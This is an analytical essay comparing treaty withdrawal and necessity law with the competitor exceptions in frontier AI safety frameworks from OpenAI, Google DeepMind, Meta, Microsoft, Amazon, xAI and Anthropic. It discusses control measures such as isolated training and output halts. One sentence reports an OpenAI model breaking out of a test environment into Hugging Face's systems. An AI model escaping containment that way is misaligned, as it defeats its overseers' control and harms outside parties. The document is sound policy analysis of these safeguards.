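In 2025 five members of the Ottawa convention decided to leave because they feared Russia, which had never joined and was using mines extensively in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal was due to take effect six months after notice, the last on 20 February 2026. The governments argued that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their armies needed every available means of defence. Unlike Bush's notes of 2001, their explanation cited a particular country and a publicly observable war.

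None of the five was at war, so the rule about armed conflict did not delay their withdrawal. It may even have led them to leave sooner. A government that expects an attack and wants to use mines has to give notice at least six months before the attack, or the war will block its exit. The rule therefore makes the treaty harder to leave in wartime but gives frightened members a reason to leave while they are still at peace. A similar rule in an agreement between AI companies, blocking any exit once a race had begun, might lead nervous companies to quit at the first rumour of a race.

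Ukraine already belonged to the convention when Russia invaded in 2022, so a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. President Volodymyr Zelensky still signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025. In July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention instead, arguing that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Several other members objected that the convention does not permit suspension.

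Ukraine has a powerful moral case, since it is fighting for its existence against an army that uses the same weapon without restraint. Its legal case is much weaker, because a change of circumstances normally counts only if the parties did not foresee it. The convention's drafters plainly foresaw that a member might be at war, and they wrote a rule for that situation, which suspension would defeat. If other members accept Ukraine's argument, any government at war will be able to avoid the rule by calling its action a suspension.

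### The law of necessity

A state may also be excused for breaking a treaty obligation on grounds of "necessity", even if the treaty contains no exception. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for this plea in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community. A state cannot use the plea if the obligation rules it out or if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

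The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of these conditions in 1997 in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build the dams together. Hungary began suspending its share of the work in May 1989 and later abandoned the project, arguing that the dams would damage the region's groundwater and Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but found the dangers too uncertain and distant to justify stopping work in 1989. It also thought Hungary had other ways to deal with them, such as treating the water.

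The Court added that Hungary could not have relied on a state of necessity even if one had existed, because Hungary had helped bring it about. Hungary had signed the treaty knowing the project's general effects. It asked to slow the work in 1983 but later agreed to speed it up, three months before the first suspension.

Three other parts of the judgment bear on exception clauses. The Court held that a state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. It also held that necessity does not end a treaty, so the duty to comply revives when the emergency ends. Finally, it said that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to happen. Advocates of racing to build advanced AI could use this last point, since they argue that waiting for visible danger means waiting too long. They would still have to prove that the danger was inevitable, and most of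 them do not claim that it is.

The ban on pleading a self-made emergency is hard to apply because few states play no part in causing their own crises. Under the Commission's commentary, the ban applies only if the state's contribution was "sufficiently substantial" and not merely incidental. After Argentina's economic collapse in 2001, foreign investors sued it over its emergency measures, and arbitrators reached opposite conclusions about much the same events. The *CMS* tribunal (2005) found that Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis, while the *LG&E* tribunal (2006) excused Argentina for about seventeen months, from December 2001 to April 2003.

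Still, a disputed test is better than none. If a government cited an AI race it had helped to start to justify breaking a treaty, an independent court would at least have to consider how much the government had contributed to the emergency. The usual withdrawal clause does not require anyone with power over the outcome to consider this.

A state that uses a withdrawal clause may judge its own reasons for leaving, but it must leave openly and lose the benefits of membership. If it pleads necessity instead, it may remain a member, but others can judge its reasons. It must also comply again when the danger passes, and it may owe compensation. The hypothetical company clause discussed earlier lets a company judge its own reasons and remain part of the commitment, without any of the restraints that apply to states.

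### How often states leave

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the best-known study of treaty exits, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties made since 1945. That is fewer than one withdrawal for every three treaties, and many treaties have dozens of members that could have left. The count includes treaties on subjects such as labour standards and fisheries, so it is weak evidence of how governments behave when they think their survival is at stake.

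Helfer also explained why an exit clause can be good for a treaty. A government that is unsure how burdensome membership will be is more likely to join, or to accept strict obligations, if it knows it can leave. But an easy exit also encourages governments to leave when compliance becomes difficult, or to threaten to leave to win concessions, and other members will trust their promises less. Negotiators can adjust the balance with notice periods, waiting periods and requirements that governments explain their withdrawal.

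The history of the NPT supports both halves of this argument. The United States thought its Senate would not accept the treaty without an exit, and the withdrawal clause helped to reassure West Germany and Italy, which could have built nuclear weapons. Nobody can say which countries would have stayed out without it. North Korea used the clause as a bargaining tool in 1993, and the next year it received a promise of reactors and oil. The treaty had about 190 members by 2010, but North Korea was still the only one ever to have declared its withdrawal, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). Most of the others had never wanted nuclear weapons, so their staying is not strong evidence that the clause restrained them.

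A list of famous withdrawals is misleading for a related reason. Governments announce withdrawals and historians write about them, but a decision to stay usually leaves no record. The ABM Treaty is a rare exception. In a statement recorded in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972), the American delegation stated in advance what might make the United States withdraw. If the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years, American supreme interests "could be jeopardized", which would be a basis for withdrawal.

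Five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty and didn't use the ground for withdrawal that it had written itself. According to an American commentary on the treaty, the two governments agreed at their first formal review, in the autumn of 1977, that the treaty was working well and needed no changes. A count of withdrawals would omit this episode and include only the exit 24 years later.

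The count also leaves out states that break a treaty and stay in it, as the United States said Russia had done for years under the INF Treaty. So the record can't show how likely a government is to abuse an exit clause, because nobody knows how often governments declined the chance or cheated in secret. Similar information is missing for exceptions in company policies. If a board considers loosening its safeguards because of a rival and decides against it, outsiders will probably never hear about it unless the policy requires the company to publish the decision.

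## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others wrote about competitors

AI companies have written competitor exceptions into their policies, some of them hard to recognise. OpenAI's policy explicitly lets it lower its safeguards if a rival is careless. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon judge a model's danger partly by comparing it with what other tools can already do, which may have the same effect without an explicit clause. A company with no exception can also rewrite its policy when a rival catches up.

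### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI's first promise about competitors was the opposite of a race-pressure exception. Its Charter of April 2018 expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would be settled in case-by-case agreements, but the Charter suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

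A competitor exception lets a company relax its safety commitments when a rival makes progress, whereas OpenAI's Charter promises that the company will stop competing with the rival and help it. A company can hold both positions, because the Charter concerns a careful rival and an exception usually concerns a careless one. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives the Charter's promise some support, since teams in the model take fewer risks when a rival's success is less bad for them. A developer that expects to join the winning project has less reason to cut corners to beat it.

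Under its Charter, OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful enough to deserve its help and close enough to building AGI. A company that thinks it is the safest developer will seldom find a rival that qualifies. The Charter also gives no guidance on a rival that is fairly careful but less so than OpenAI would like, which is probably how most AI companies see one another.

### The competitor clause of 2025

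Version 2 of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, is dated 15 April 2025 and covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model with "High" capability makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open an entirely new route, so OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

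Section 4.3 contains the exception. It applies if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area", on four conditions:

- It must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
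- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

These terms are stricter than Karnofsky's sample escape clause because they require a rival to have already done something dangerous, so a rumour about next month's product should not be enough. They are weaker than METR's version because OpenAI doesn't have to exhaust other remedies or admit that its own work is no longer safe.

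Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This is partly right, because the clause covers Critical systems. But the rival must also lack comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must meet all four conditions. Even then, the clause still requires safeguards, though at a lower level.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" but did not say than what. The framework itself compares them with the careless rival's safeguards, but someone who read only the announcement might imagine a fixed standard.

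That floor can be very low. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop only 20%. If OpenAI weakened its filters to stop only 30%, it would still meet the last condition, despite having given up most of its protection. If another company then released a model whose filters stop 5%, OpenAI could cite that company and weaken its filters further. The condition would at least prevent OpenAI from using the clause to become the least protective developer.

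"More protective" is also hard to apply when companies use different safeguards. The framework lists refusals that hold up when users try to trick the model, monitoring users, and selling only to trusted customers as separate ways to prevent misuse. A rival might have weak filters but sell only to laboratories it has vetted. OpenAI would have to decide whether its own strong filters and open sign-up were more protective, and the clause gives no common scale for comparing them.

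The condition on overall risk therefore has to provide most of the restraint. It is a marginal-risk test and leaves "meaningfully" undefined, so small adjustments by several companies could still add up.

OpenAI checks its own use of section 4.3. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and may decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision. These are the framework's general rules, since section 4.3 has no procedure of its own, but they specify who decides better than many policies do.

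The group may ask for independent expert opinions, but no outsider has to confirm OpenAI's judgements. OpenAI has to share information only about its claim that it remains more protective than its rival. It doesn't have to publish its evidence that the rival triggered the clause or its assessment of overall risk. A company under commercial pressure is most likely to deceive itself about those two judgements.

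How hard it is to confirm the trigger depends on what the rival has done. If it has published its model's weights, anyone can test what the model can do and remove its refusals. If it sells access through its own servers, OpenAI can test the model but may not see how the rival monitors its use, and may mistake undisclosed safeguards for missing ones. If the rival has only developed the model internally, OpenAI will rarely have evidence that could be called "rigorous". OpenAI's announcement mentions only a rival that "releases" a system, but the framework says "develop or release", which also covers models kept internal.

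There is no sign that OpenAI has used the exception. Using it openly would require a public acknowledgement, and the company's major safety announcements in the second half of 2026 concern tighter safeguards. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because the framework gives OpenAI another way to take account of careless rivals without acknowledging anything.

### A quieter route in the same framework

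Before OpenAI releases a High-capability model, the Safety Advisory Group has to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The factors it considers under Section 4.2 of the framework include the model's capability, the ways the model could cause harm, and how well the safeguards work. The group also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", which it judges by reviewing other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards.

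If a rival's model already gave novices effective help with a biological weapon, the group could conclude that OpenAI's own model added little to the danger and that moderate filters were therefore enough. OpenAI would then be applying its ordinary rule rather than an exception, so it would not have to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously, acknowledge an adjustment or stay more protective than the rival.

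A stricter reading is possible because lawyers often assume that a specific rule controls a general one. OpenAI could hold that section 4.3 governs any loosening because of a competitor, while section 4.2 only lists what the group should consider. OpenAI has also promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments, and an honest account would mention a competitor that influenced the decision. But section 4.2 doesn't refer the group to the conditions in section 4.3, and a company in a hurry has a reason to prefer the reading with fewer conditions.

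Fixed baselines would avoid this problem, and OpenAI's thresholds already use them. Besides the 2021 baseline for biological weapons, the company measures a model's effect on AI research against its researchers' output in 2024. A rival's later release can't change either baseline, so competitors have little influence on the thresholds. They can still influence OpenAI's judgement about what to do once a model crosses one.

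### OpenAI's statements in 2026

OpenAI has published several safety documents since version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, but none is known to have changed the competitor clause. In May 2026, when it released a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach. In August, after one of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite, a stronger word than OpenAI used.

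In Version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it announced that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it still linked readers to the April 2025 announcement. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime, and "we expect" is weaker than a promise, but the update seems to have come too late, if it has come at all.

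OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes how the company handles a model from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI divides this process into research, use by employees and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. In the later stages, it relies more on the model's own good behaviour, filters and investigating misuse. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage.

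OpenAI trains its most capable models without a live internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training and held back a model to meet its standards, and that it accepts slower releases in exchange for stronger evidence.

Neither account mentions a competitor clause or any change to the Preparedness Framework. The safeguards are described only as current practice, but they could serve as a minimum if OpenAI promised to keep them whatever its rivals did. Isolation during training would suit such a promise, since a rival's careless product gives OpenAI no reason to let its own unfinished models onto the internet.

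OpenAI's disclosure rules have a similar limit. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident in which a safeguard failed, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This procedure would not obviously cover a decision to lower a safeguard.

### Google DeepMind's condition

In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

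OpenAI's clause requires a rival to have built something dangerous, but Google DeepMind's condition requires only that others have failed to adopt similar protections, which was already true of many developers at the time. The condition sets no standard of evidence, no duty to tell anyone and no minimum level of protection. However, "may depend" doesn't commit the company to loosening anything, and Google DeepMind was at least open about a calculation that other companies may make in private.

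The company's reason is that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer uses them. Protecting model weights from theft is the clearest example, because a thief who wants a dangerous model needs to steal only one. The benefit of one company's security therefore depends on how likely the thief is to succeed elsewhere.

Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and the chances of theft are independent. If only the careful company had such a model, cutting its yearly chance of theft from 10% to 1% would reduce the total risk by nine percentage points. If a careless rival has a 20% chance of losing its own model, the same effort reduces the chance that a thief obtains at least one model from 28% to 20.8%. That reduction of 7.2 points is 80% of the original benefit. If the rival's chance of theft is 90%, the benefit is less than one point, and if the rival has published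 its weights, the effort has no benefit against this kind of misuse.

The argument is therefore strong when almost anyone can already get a dangerous model, and fairly weak when a rival is merely less secure. It is weaker still for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because a rival's failure to control its own model doesn't make the developer's model safer. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 includes thresholds for this risk, as METR's December 2025 comparison notes.

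Google DeepMind's definition of dangerous help with weapons depends less on what competitors release. According to METR's excerpt from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company measures additional harm against a baseline "without generative AI". A rival's chatbot doesn't raise that baseline, so Google DeepMind can't conclude that a model is below the threshold just because a competitor sells a similar one. At least in version 2.0, however, the company left open whether it would act on what it measured.

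### Danger measured against other tools

The passages METR quotes from Meta's framework contain no separate competitor clause, but the word "uniquely" in the framework's main threshold could have the same effect. Meta defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could lead to catastrophe. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company has promised to stop development.

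Suppose Meta builds a model that would let a small group make a dangerous pathogen. If no other tool could do this, the model uniquely enables the attack and Meta must stop. If a rival already sells a model with the same ability, Meta could argue that its own model isn't unique, so its promise to stop doesn't apply and it has no exception to announce. Whether Meta has to stop could therefore depend on which company's model appears first, even if the two are equally dangerous and appear only a week apart.

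Meta could also read the word more strictly, to mean that an attacker could not succeed without any advanced AI system. Under that reading, a rival's model would make no difference. The excerpt doesn't make clear which reading is right, but Meta could clarify this in one sentence by naming a baseline.

OpenAI tracks only dangers that are "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the harm with existing tools. In a footnote it credits Meta's framework as an influence on its criteria, and Meta's test of novelty uses nearly the same words. But OpenAI added that the existing tools are, for example, those "available as of 2021", and that they exclude frontier AI. This prevents one company's dangerous release from becoming the baseline for judging the next company's release.

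Microsoft's framework rates a model's weapons capability as low if the model gives only information "that is already publicly available". Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to tools already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. A model meets Amazon's threshold for weapons help only if it provides substantial help beyond other publicly available research or tools. Both companies published these frameworks in February 2025.

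Such wording makes sense because a model that repeats a textbook doesn't make anyone much more dangerous, and treating it as a weapons risk would restrict useful science for no benefit. The difficulty arises when "available" includes other companies' AI models. Amazon doesn't make clear whether a rival's paid service counts as a publicly available tool. Microsoft refers more explicitly to downloadable models, which have the strongest case for inclusion because nobody can withdraw them once people have copies. But if Microsoft counts every such model, whoever publishes the most dangerous one permanently raises Microsoft's baseline.

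An exception that works through a marginal definition will be the hardest for outsiders to notice. The company can report that its model is below the threshold, and readers who don't know the baseline will take that as a statement about the model alone. To use an open clause, a company has to claim that something unusual has happened.

### Silence and the right to amend

xAI's framework is looser from the start. The company introduced the thresholds and procedures in it as ones that it "may utilize", in the wording METR quotes. A company that has only said it may do something does not need an exception in order to stop doing it. METR's count also has xAI and Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting a deployment, but not among those with conditions for halting development. If a rival pulls ahead, neither company needs permission from its own framework to keep training.

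The lack of a competitor exception can therefore mean that a company has made a firm promise or that it has promised very little. Readers have to check what the company promised to tell which. A policy would be strict as written if it required the company to halt, measured danger against a fixed baseline and had no competitor exception.

A safety commitment is only as firm as the rule for changing it. All twelve frameworks that METR compared include provisions for updating them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the leadership decides, as it does for releases, so the leadership can both use the competitor exception and rewrite it.

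OpenAI may find it easier to amend its framework than to use the exception openly. The exception requires it to confirm a rival's conduct, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and tell the public that it has lowered its own, while an amendment needs only a recommendation, a decision and a new version. Governments seem to have made a similar choice when they used anti-dumping rules far more than the trade escape clause, which was more demanding. Strict conditions on an exception may mainly push companies to amend their frameworks instead, unless the amendment rules are also strict.

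Amending a policy at least lets outsiders compare the old and new texts. If OpenAI lowered its standard in a new version, a careful reader could find the change, as Zhu did for hundreds of other changes. A company that decides a model's marginal risk is small may leave no such record. A marginal-risk test with a moving baseline therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as an explicit exception, though it sounds more technical and attracts less criticism.

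### The seven questions applied

The table compares the four provisions that most clearly let competitors affect a company's safeguards. Meta's column assumes the looser reading of "uniquely".

| Question | OpenAI's competitor clause | OpenAI's baseline test | Google DeepMind's condition (v2.0) | Meta's "uniquely enable" test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Other companies have deployed models past the same thresholds | Others have not adopted similar protocols | Another tool already enables the same attack |
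| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership; the board may reverse it | OpenAI's leadership; the board may reverse it | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| Evidence | "Rigorous" confirmation, with no outside check | A review of other models and public evidence of their safeguards | No standard | Meta's own risk assessment |
| Notice | Public acknowledgement, with no deadline | None beyond the usual report on a major release | None | None |
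| How much it may relax | Safeguards in one capability area, if overall risk does not meaningfully rise | Whatever still counts as "sufficient" | Any protocol in the framework | The duty to stop does not apply |
| Remaining floor | More protective than the rival | None specified | None specified | Rules for Meta's lower risk levels |
| Return | No date or event | Only if OpenAI reassesses the model | No date or event | Only if Meta reassesses the model |

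OpenAI's open clause is the best of these on nearly every question, partly because it is the only one that a company wrote as an exception and so had to justify. In all four, the company itself judges whether the conditions are met, and none sets a date on which the original safeguards return. A marginal test could in principle correct itself, because the baseline falls when a dangerous rival product disappears, but only if the company repeats the test, which it has little reason to do once it has released its model.

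### The companies' reasons and the objections

OpenAI says it included its clause because a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. That argument is sound where attackers can easily switch products, but, as with the invented clause, it supports looser filters and not weaker security for model weights. Section 4.3 refers only to "safeguards", a word OpenAI elsewhere uses to include security controls. Excluding those controls from the clause would require little sacrifice from the company and would set a minimum level of protection that the clause couldn't lower.

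Companies also fear falling behind their competitors. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that commercial competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". They also argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post. But falling behind is not among the conditions in OpenAI's clause, which concern the rival's safeguards and the overall risk. The fear of falling behind is a better argument for common rules, which the post proposed, than for exceptions that each company makes for itself.

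A stronger reason to loosen safeguards is that withholding help could leave people less safe. If criminals can buy a rival's model that finds security flaws, the defenders of hospitals and power grids need one at least as good, and strict filters might stop them from using it. OpenAI already has a more limited way to address this: it offers stronger cyber capabilities to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak, and a specialised life-science model to vetted researchers. A company that can serve defenders separately has less need to loosen its safeguards for everyone else.

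The main objection to all these provisions is that they let the least careful company influence the others. OpenAI anticipated this and said it would stay more protective than its rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". That condition prevents a company from matching its least careful rival, but it still allows the "boiling frog" dynamic, in which safety standards fall a long way in small steps. A fixed limit on absolute risk would prevent this, but anyone who prefers it to marginal tests has to accept that, in at least some cases, a careful company would have to withhold a product while a worse one stayed on sale.

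The wording of a policy is good evidence of what a company has permitted itself to do, but it doesn't reliably predict what the company will do. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in 2026 even though its competitor clause was still available, and a company with a stricter policy might have amended it to loosen its safeguards. Readers also can't tell from the wording which baseline a safety team used in a particular decision unless the company publishes it. Each company could easily improve on this by reporting, with every major release, whether it would have approved the same safeguards if no competitor's model existed. If the answer was no, readers would know the company had made an exception, even if it didn't call it one.

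## How Anthropic's competitor exception changed, 2023–2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of the frontier safety frameworks, has always made some allowance for other developers, and the allowance has grown. Anthropic's example in the 2023 version was a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the exception covered any other developer that was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models only when it has good evidence about its rivals, so it no longer needs an exception to go ahead. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December.

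### The emergency clause of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based version 1.0 on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Models at the time needed only ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to provide the matching safeguards.

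Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to test its models each time their effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms) grew fourfold. It designed the tests to detect capabilities slightly below the levels that worried it. If a model reached that earlier threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, the company would stop training and work out how serious the danger was.

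The exception appears among the rules for updating the policy. Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause "imminent global catastrophe if not stopped". AI also had to be useful in defending against that actor. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would publicly present "the compelling case" for doing so as far as possible.

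A danger like this would probably meet Walzer's two tests, and a competitor's product launch would not. Because the clause refers to defence, the loosening also has to help stop the bad actor, not just save Anthropic from falling behind. But the words "such as" make the rogue state an example, so Anthropic could have argued that some other emergency qualified. The clause also requires consulting a government, which is much weaker than needing its permission. It sets no minimum restrictions that must stay in place and no date on which the loosened ones return.

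Version 1.0 measured danger against what people could do without advanced AI. Anthropic accepted that this baseline might change, for example if defences against biological attacks improved. But in a footnote it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, to avoid a "race to the bottom", so a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous model from Anthropic acceptable.

*Responsible Scaling*, in which the AI policy think tank IAPS compared company policies with government guidance, pointed out that Anthropic's policy mentioned contact with governments only in the narrow case of a bad actor. It recommended that the company specify when it would tell the authorities about other risks it had found.

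### The footnote of 2024

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the emergency clause with a footnote. In it, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer were to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding only a little risk of its own. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

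The emergency exception had become a competitor exception, and almost every condition for using it was easier to meet. It now applied to any other developer, not only a clearly bad actor, and required a serious risk rather than an imminent global catastrophe. Lower safeguards no longer had to help anyone defend against the danger. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would lobby the government, but it no longer promised to consult the government before deciding.

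The reasoning about risk is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI's 2025 clause allows lower safeguards only if they do not meaningfully increase overall risk, so OpenAI at least has to judge whether they would. Anthropic's footnote treated the small increase in risk as a consequence of the rival's behaviour and did not require anyone to check it. Like other marginal-risk arguments, this one is more plausible for misuse than for loss of control, but the footnote covered thresholds for automated AI research as well as weapons. It also applied when a rival was only "on track" to pass a threshold, before any dangerous product existed.

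Anthropic's change log for version 2.0 lists eleven notable revisions, including how often the company would test its models, but omits the new exception. In it, Anthropic wrote that the update maintained its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu's study of policy revisions found this sort of weakening hard to identify from companies' accounts.

The footnote did have one procedural strength. Anthropic attached it to the sentence about how it would change the policy. Changes required board approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in the company's governance, and Anthropic promised to publish any new version before it took effect. If lowering the safeguards counted as a policy change, as the footnote's placement suggests, Anthropic could not have done it secretly or on the chief executive's authority alone.

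Unless Anthropic chose to use the footnote, its policy required more caution when the company was uncertain about its own models. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the footnote unchanged. It also kept a rule that if the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. If the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

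### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented it as an attempt to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company no longer described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also dropped its plan to specify stricter safeguards for each new level of danger, an approach it now considered "overly rigid".

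Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change mainly by arguing that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and improve the outcome. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

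That concession matters because the old footnote already covered the situation. Anthropic could have waited until a rival became dangerous and then used the footnote's exception, which required it to acknowledge the overall risk and campaign for regulation. Instead, it amended the policy first, so it never used the exception or had to meet those conditions.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms supports the collective-action argument for making restraint conditional on a rival's, but only for a firm that starts by holding back and stops holding back if its rival races. Anthropic's new policy works in the other direction. Williams and Freund of GovAI explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short, while under the new one it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others strengthen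 theirs or if it has a clear lead.

If two companies both adopted the old footnote, each would start with its safeguards in place, and neither would have grounds to loosen them until the other became dangerous. If two evenly matched companies both adopted the new approach, neither would have to hold back first. Each could point out that the other had not yet shown it was safe, and both could proceed without breaking any promises.

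The rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It describes the recommendations as goals that it will work towards and promote, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out both for four kinds of danger:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
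|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and share specific threats and policy ideas with officials | A similar argument covering well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
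| A model has the access and ability to sabotage high-stakes work | Report on its abilities, its behaviour and how Anthropic monitors it | A strong argument that it will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| A model automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards, and published reports with outside review | Strong arguments covering attackers backed by major states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the model's own goals |

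For known weapons, Anthropic's plan is close to its recommendation, which it expects to meet. The two differ most on automated research, where the plan is mostly a list of projects and the recommendation is a standard of safety. Anthropic now only recommends security against state-level thieves for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress, whereas version 2.2 required that security before the company could have such a model.

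Some of the projects come from a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Such goals can still be useful. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one, an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. But a company can complete every project on such a list and still have a model that fails the recommended standard.

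### What counts as "highly capable"

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to models it calls "highly capable". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The company has defined that threshold in three ways since February 2026.

In version 3.0, the model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer either to AI progress as a whole or to the productivity of individual researchers. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, specified AI progress as a whole and gave two ways to cross the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the company observed or expected progress at double the rate it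 would expect without significant help from AI. The second way also required automation to be a plausible cause of much of the faster progress.

In July, version 3.4 made the test of doubled progress harder to meet. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The company explained that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI help only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at its old pace.

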